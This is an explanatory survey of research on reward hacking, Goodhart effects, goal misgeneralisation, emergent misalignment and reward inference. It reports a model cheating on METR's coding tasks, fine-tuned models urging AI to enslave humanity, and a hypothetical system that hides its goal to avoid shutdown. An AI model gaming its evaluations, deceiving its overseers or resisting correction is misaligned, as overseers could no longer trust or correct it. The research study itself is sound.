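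Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. Any gain on the proxy means that at least one more of the two rewarded rooms is clean, which offsets the loss if the kitchen is no longer cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

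Now suppose the robot can randomise its actions. One policy always cleans only the attic, which gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, which gives a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable once the robot can randomise, even though it was safe for the eight fixed policies.

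Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that one's. Then an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also contain open sets.

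The proof is simplest for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and follow it throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two policies in different proportions gives every value in between on each reward. Any other policy therefore has the same proxy reward as one mixture and the same true reward as a possibly different mixture. If the two mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures are therefore the same, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

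With a finite set of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result, requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. Unhackability can be easy to prove for a very small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable when the only policies compared are the one that maximises that reward and a reference policy.

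*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is too restrictive to be useful. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a pair as hackable even if the two disagree only about behaviour that no search would find. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody needs to worry that training will find this behaviour. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee for nearly all proxies, but it does not show how often optimising one does harm.

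### Measuring the decline

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the score on a true objective changes as optimisation raises the score on a learned proxy. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels, and the researchers kept 10% of them for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer without human judges, they could track the proxy and gold scores together.

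They optimised the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd);
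- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy, among other things. For best-of-n, the first formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. This was a good test, though narrower than the values of n suggest, since d rises only from about 2.4 to 3.2 between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger had little effect on how far the proxy and gold scores diverged. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model and acted much like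 stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the decline. If the errors had been independent and normal, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy score but would never have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the quality of the answers, since the reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

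The experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, and its gold standard was itself a model trained on human preferences, so it measured how far one proxy diverged from another. Later training methods often replace the reward model with a program that checks an answer, for example by running tests on code. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the basic problem remains, because a checker that looks only at final answers gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a valid solution. They propose that all these methods compress a complicated goal into a simple score, and that stronger optimisation pushes models to exploit what the score leaves out. This proposal is a way to organise many reported failures, not a fitted curve like Gao and colleagues'.

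### Does every gap end in failure?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, combine several of these results into an argument about general-purpose AI. It has four steps:

1. Training never produces the function that truly minimises the specified objective. The hypothesis class may not contain that function (approximation error), the data are finite (estimation error), and the search stops before it finds the best fit (optimisation error).
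2. The specified objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation, such gaps can produce the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further progress on the objective harms the real goal. Maier and colleagues call this a "plausible default" for general-purpose systems.
4. Nobody can state the real goal mathematically, so nobody can know the tail of the error or the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Developers therefore need a limit on optimisation.

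They add that a capable enough system, optimised past this point, would tend to resist correction.

The first two steps are true of any realistic project, but they establish only that the gaps are not zero. A classifier that mislabels one image in a billion would satisfy the first step. Suppose the proxy never differs from the real goal by more than some amount δ, for any function the search could select. The function with the highest proxy score then falls short of the best possible function by at most 2δ on the real goal, because the proxy score can be at most δ too high for the first and δ too low for the second. This bound holds however hard anyone optimises, so a nonzero gap is not enough to establish the strong form of Goodhart's law.

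Maier and colleagues could reply that nobody has such a bound for a language model. This is a good reply, because training and testing limit a model's average error on familiar inputs, while a hard search may select functions that behave very differently on other inputs. The dispute is therefore about how large the gap becomes where a search can reach.

The argument for the third step is weaker. Maier and colleagues write that avoiding the strong form requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal. But in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a bounded goal with an exponential error, the goal has no tail and optimisation still does no harm. With independent normal distributions, optimisation helps even when the error has a much larger variance than the goal. Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors does not require the error to have the thinner tail either. Selecting by a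 threshold can make the expected goal worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal in an unfavourable way.

Not knowing the tail also doesn't seem to justify making the strong form the default. If nobody can tell which regime a system is in, it could be in the benign one. Maier and colleagues accept that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, yet they warn in their abstract that continued optimisation could lead to "predictable and irreversible loss of control". Their first step also partly counteracts their third, since a search that stops early has optimised the faulty objective less.

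The conclusion is still worth taking seriously, because human goals have many aspects that no training objective measures, and a search can make any of them worse in exchange for a slightly higher score. Such errors are not independent of the goal, so the reassuring theorems about independent errors do not apply. Gao and colleagues found that the gold-standard score declined under further optimisation rather than levelling off. They could also predict where the decline would begin, which counts against the claim that nobody can locate the harmful point in advance. However, they could do so only because they had a gold standard to measure against. For a goal that nobody can score, caution about optimisation is reasonable even though no theorem proves that disaster is the normal outcome.

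### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into a related problem in measuring ability when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article by Transformer, describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

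The score on each task is a proxy for the ability to do that kind of work, but a model can sometimes get the score by breaking the rules or exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. METR detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how those attempts were treated, and Research & Development World reports by how much.

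| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest and is well outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, because the evaluation involved sensitive information.

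In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this resembles the teacher who changes the grades, because the model raised its score without the achievement the score was supposed to record. Each way of scoring the cheating depends on an assumption about how the model would have done without it. Counting it as failure assumes the model could not have completed those tasks honestly, and underestimates the model if that is wrong. Counting it as success assumes the model would have completed all of them. Discarding the attempts assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but the model had cheated on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. The recorded scores don't show which assumption is right. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again, provided the model did not find new ones.

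## What do systems learn when their training data fit several targets?

Closing the loopholes in METR's tasks would improve the objective, but even a correct objective does not determine which target a system learns when several fit the training data equally well. Researchers have studied this by training systems on such data, then testing them on inputs where the targets disagree.

A system that scores low on those new inputs may have learned a different target, or it may be incompetent there. Similarly, a student who gets zero on a French exam may have answered every question in fluent Spanish, or may have left it blank. To show that a system learned the wrong target, researchers need evidence that it is still skilled on the new inputs and that some other target predicts its behaviour better than the intended one does.

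### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A setting called the seed determines a network's random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks with the same design, data and objective, differing only in their seed, could score alike on held-out data but differ on stress tests, which present conditions that the held-out data do not cover. They called this underspecification. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues suggest that underspecification may be one reason networks fail under new conditions.

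A spread of scores across seeds shows that training did not determine how the networks would handle the stress test. But a network with a low score might have relied on a different feature or been close to guessing, so the spread does not reveal what any of them learned instead.

Geirhos and colleagues, also in 2020, described a more specific failure called shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the usual data but not under other conditions. The scanner mark is a shortcut, and so is the handwritten digit in the experiment with photographs of vehicles.

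These two papers are no longer recent, but the chest X-ray tests of 2025 suggest that the problem persists. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson succeeded by retraining only a network's final layer, which suggests that many of these failures come from a wrong target rather than a lack of ability.

### Did a model of the planets learn gravity?

Astronomers once had two theories that fit the same orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let him predict the planet's position almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity, which also applied to many problems that Kepler's ellipses did not.

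Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would take the same step. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

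The researchers could not tell from accurate predictions whether the network had learned Newton's theory, because a rule that only describes orbits would also make accurate predictions. So they tested how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task. They call this test an inductive bias probe because the way a network generalises depends on its inductive bias.

In a simple example of the probe, a piece starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a network trains on sequences of its moves (left, right or stay). The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" are equivalent because both leave the piece on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 sequences labeled by their final square. They then test it on other sequences, and repeat the process with 100 sets of labels. If the network has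 learned to track the piece, it should give the same answer for two sequences that end on the same square, and often give different answers for two that end on different squares.

Every design tested learned to predict legal moves perfectly. But the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating equivalent sequences alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78. Both were trained on the same data with the same objective, which is good evidence that a network's design affects which rule it learns when several fit the data.

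For the planets, the state consists of their masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The transformer did badly on this version of the probe, often giving similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on the forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made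 the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

### Was the task possible?

This failure would mean little if no method could have done better. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit, so the size of the force on it is very hard to infer from its positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force measurements from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay fixed along an orbit and only the distance changes, so two measurements should have been enough to predict the other forces. They also tried a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. From its predictions, the search program recovered Newton's law in all five samples. A new transformer trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses also failed.

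So a learner that represented the situation correctly could have done the task. However, the five formulas are weak evidence that the network had learned five laws of gravity. A search program has to return some formula, and if the network's predictions are mostly noise, it will probably return a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network behaves as if it constructed different laws.

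Their experiment with the board game Othello gives better evidence of a particular substitute. Networks trained to predict moves chose legal ones more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the resulting board still had exactly the right set of legal moves. All five designs also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. A network can predict a legal next move without distinguishing such boards.

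The networks had still learned a lot about the board. On the new task of judging which player had more pieces, a transformer already trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The probe therefore does not seem to justify concluding that a network has learned only superficial rules.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the leading language models of 2025, whose training text contains plenty of physics. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

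### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of a few design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of random numbers, which training then adjusted, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the network had only a rough map of space, on which a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network is unlikely to learn a law that depends on distance if it cannot represent distances accurately.

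They trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up as a network predicted further ahead, and the predicted path sometimes ran into the sun. To prevent this, they added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and measured how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity. In the table, 1 means perfect recovery.

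| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A little physics explains this result. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is its position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue its motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Consider a circular orbit of radius 1 in Liu and colleagues' simulations, where the acceleration is 1 and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to about (1.02, 0.20). The pull moves it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.98, 0.20), which is back on the circle. A network that sees only two positions has to estimate this pull in some way, while one that sees a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow it.

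The network given a hundred positions predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. So anyone who chose between these networks by their predictions would have chosen the one that learned Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's forces by restricting the network to two positions, and they knew to do this because Newton's equation needs only two. This assumption is, as they say, much weaker than building in the law of gravity, but it is still background theory, and the orbits alone would not have led anyone to choose it.

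Liu and colleagues' results explain much of the original failure but don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Liu and colleagues showed that a formula can recover the force from the network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network would use such a quantity on a new task, and they warn that researchers can often recover several descriptions of the world from the same network without finding out which one it uses. Liu and colleagues' task was also easier. Every sun in their simulations had the same pull, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment.

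### The agent that ran past the coin

People can often tell more easily what an agent has learned, because they can watch where it goes. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different computer-generated levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent could therefore earn the full reward by going to the coin or by going right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had not lost its skill.

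An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes pick it up by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

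Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger percentages reduced it further. These levels served the same purpose as an X-ray film that shows a lesion but no scanner mark, because going right no longer always led to the reward.

A few exceptions in the training data are not always enough to make a system learn the intended target. In another experiment, an agent had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide. These agents still relied on location instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

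### Which wrong target?

The agent's behaviour in CoinRun fits "go right", but it could also have been heading for the wall. To test which it was doing, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

Their training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. Its estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two networks learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

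In another maze, the agent's target in training was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass the line to reach the gem. The choice was a mistake if the designers cared about shape but not if they cared about colour, and the training levels fit both targets. A continuation of the data is wrong only relative to the intended target, though the term "misgeneralisation" can suggest that the data have one correct continuation.

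A system can learn a substitute that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In a third game, the agent got a reward for opening chests and used up one key for each. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

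### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

Langosco and colleagues propose a mathematical test for these cases. Let τ be the path that a system takes. One explanation of τ is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward R. The other is that it came from a "device", meaning a fixed rule d that links situations to actions without aiming at anything. They calculate the probability of the path under each explanation:

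- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible rewards;
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices.

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it gets a low reward in the new setting and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its paths.

Langosco and colleagues tried this test on a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training, and the test gave a 99.99% probability that its path came from an agent with a goal. A second policy had memorised a route and got stuck when the researchers moved its starting point. Its probability was about 7%. The test distinguished the two policies correctly, but it requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each. The researchers acknowledge that such a list is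 hard to write down and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would soon get it to do the task well. This condition excludes systems that could not have done what their designers wanted, though the definition of capability is provisional, according to Shah and colleagues. The system's behaviour must also fit some goal other than the intended one, and not fit the intended one. They do not assume that the system explicitly represents a goal.

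### Four more cases

One agent studied by Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which varied between episodes. During training it often had an expert partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated skilfully around the obstacles and followed this partner, accumulating penalties. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards. This is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and it is more informative than most such demonstrations because the researchers had not designed it to happen. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a case of incompetence.

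Language models can fail in this way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns in an expression and then evaluates it. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the arithmetic, so its behaviour fits the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

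A system can also create the new situation itself. In a third example, an agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down every tree.

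The fourth case is harder to classify. InstructGPT was an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the examples as well as the intended target did. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the model correctly learned an objective that was wrongly specified. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how the raters scored answers to harmful requests.

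Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples do not show how common it is. They also describe a hypothetical system that pursues a different goal but behaves as intended during training because its developers would otherwise shut it down. Its behaviour in training would be identical to that of the intended system, so neither tests of that behaviour nor even a perfect reward could distinguish the two. None of these experiments found such a system.

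### A lesson in insecure code

Developers first train a language model on text, which is called pretraining, and then fine-tune it on much smaller datasets. The fine-tuning data can therefore fit many targets that the model already has the knowledge to pursue.

The best-known example comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025 and published it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned several models on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity,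 and others gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A referee's summary in the published *Peer Review File* adds that it was also absent when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code, a finding related to a remedy called inoculation prompting. A well-meaning assistant could have written the replies in all of these controls. The original examples fit "write insecure code" and "act like an assistant that means harm" equally well, but the controls make the second explanation much less natural.

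Ordinary incompetence doesn't explain this behavior. A model that had merely got worse would give confused or mistaken answers, and the educational version should have damaged it about as much, since the code was nearly the same. It would also be misleading to say the model had acquired the goal of causing harm. About four in five of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and an agent with a fixed goal would probably be more consistent.

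### What a model brings from pretraining

The examples of insecure code contain no political opinions or advice on committing crimes, so the model must have got the material for those answers elsewhere. Several groups have suggested that the model learns a range of personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning makes a malicious one more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews some of the evidence for this. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues found features in a model's internal activity that correspond to misaligned personas and can be used to steer its behaviour. Other researchers compared a model's activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activity along the direction between the two.

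*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more direct test. The paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of harmful fine-tuning data have in common. These directions exist before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment, which rose with the size of the addition to 45.4%. Removing them from the parameter updates instead of the activity had almost no effect (26.6% misalignment).

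Removing the persona feature directions from the model's activity prevents the bad answers, and adding them produces bad answers. This makes it less likely that the correlation between persona features and bad answers is just a side effect of fine-tuning. However, adding a direction shows only that it can cause misalignment, not that fine-tuning always works through it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. This could be part of the explanation, but erosion alone does not explain why the implied purpose of the code matters. Nearly identical code does much less damage when it is presented as part of a security course.

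*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects that such explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines how similar the model's representations of different data are, and whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given how the base model represents the data. If the model already represents insecure code and malicious advice as closely related, fine-tuning on one could affect the other through ordinary generalisation. The result would then surprise mainly people who expected the model to represent the two separately.

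Outside researchers cannot easily test how pretraining influences a commercial model, because they cannot repeat the pretraining with different text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) instead uses a small artificial world in which each task has an aligned and a misaligned version. The experimenters controlled how much of each version the model saw in pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on the misaligned version of one task and measured how far the change spread across 96 combinations of subject and task.

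The amount of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on the spread when the fine-tuning task was easy. When the task was hard, more of this data raised the spread from about 0.20 to 0.37, relative to the change in the fine-tuned task itself. So earlier exposure to such data can make narrow fine-tuning generalise more widely, but filtering it out of pretraining might not prevent the spread in every case. Results from a small model in an artificial world are also only a rough guide to a model trained on much of the internet.

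In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule during fine-tuning to see whether the same narrow data could produce a model that learned the task but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong run that did so with a similar or lower training loss. This fits other work from 2026, reviewed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, which argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Other training methods might still find a narrow solution.

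Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. This activity predicted how aligned the answer to each question would be afterwards. Activity in the earlier pretrained model predicted this too, so some of the pattern was present before the model was trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues write that much of the mechanism remains unexplained, and they call for a science that can predict when such effects will occur. If Zhang and colleagues' result holds for other models and datasets, developers could use it to decide which questions to test most carefully before they fine-tune a model.

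## Can the target itself be learned from human behaviour?

In the experiments with coins and cheese, the researchers could state the intended target in a few words, so they could tell when an agent had missed it. Developers of a general-purpose assistant can't state their target so briefly, because people want many things that conflict or change with circumstances, and nobody has written most of them down. A natural alternative is to have the system infer the target from what people do or approve of.

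### Working backwards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy that somebody already follows and tries to infer the reward behind it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses for it. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy an expert can accept a wrong reward as long as it helps the robot do that. Someone who wants a machine to pursue people's goals for them needs the inferred reward to match what those people want.

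Either way, the algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward produces their behaviour. The simplest model assumes that people always take the best available action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people make mistakes at random but make costly mistakes less often. It gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q),

where Q is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and choose well afterwards, and β measures how reliably they choose. A third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people seek reward plus a bonus for varying their behaviour.

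Suppose coffee is worth 2 to someone and tea is worth 1. If β is 1, she chooses coffee on about 73% of mornings. An algorithm that assumes β is 1 will infer that coffee is worth one unit more than tea, but one that assumes β is 2 will infer that it is worth only half a unit more. Watching her for more mornings won't show which assumption is right.

Developers make a similar assumption when they train a reward model on people's comparisons. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a person compares two courses of behaviour with total rewards G₁ and G₂, and prefers the second with probability

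exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

This formula treats every mistake as random. If people reliably prefer the more flattering of two answers, a reward model that uses the formula will treat flattery as something they value.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an algorithm that has to infer both a person's behavioural model and their reward. They call the behavioural model a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns the policy the person follows, π = p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the algorithm is given the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation.

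Even then, every reward function remains possible, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann add that no policy is a safe choice for a machine acting on the person's behalf. Under some possible reward, each policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

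As an example, take a woman who can smoke or refrain each evening, and always smokes. The table gives four explanations of her behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for refraining | How a machine would help her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Buy her cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cigarettes away from her |
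| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing it did would matter |
| Craving: adds 1 to the reward for smoking, then takes the action with the higher total | −0.4 | 0.4 | Help her quit |

The craving explanation works because −0.4 + 1 is greater than 0.4. The other three explanations are instances of a general construction. Let π be the person's policy, and let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A rational planner with reward R_π, an anti-rational planner with reward −R_π, and an indifferent planner with zero reward all produce π.

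The rational and anti-rational explanations would still fit if the woman also paid for a course to help her quit, though her friends would take this as good evidence for the craving explanation. The rational explanation only needs an added reward of 1 for paying for the course, and the anti-rational explanation an added reward of −1. The same construction works for any policy, however detailed. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of another of Hume's arguments, that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without some further assumption.

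### Why simplicity does not select the reasonable pair

Preferring simpler pairs of planner and reward does not rule out the rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and find that it favours these explanations.

This is because a program for any pair that fits the behaviour becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few lines of code also turn a program for the policy into any of the three contrived pairs, so these pairs are close to the minimum length. Suppose the policy takes a million bits and each conversion takes 100. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the contrived pairs take at most 1,000,100. If a reasonable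 pair needed 5,000 bits more than the policy, a simplicity prior would give each contrived pair at least 2^4,900 times as much weight.

Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to expect reasonable pairs to be longer than contrived ones, though they do not prove it. Human biases are detailed and uneven. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the policy already contains these details, a reasonable pair also has to classify each piece of behaviour as a preference or a mistake, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

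Another of their results does not depend on this conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Then −p with reward −R produces the same behaviour as p with reward R. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so a reasonable planner-reward pair and its opposite have nearly the same length. Which one is shorter may depend on the programming language.

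Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting computing time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would rule out all three contrived pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other unreasonable pairs to meet that requirement.

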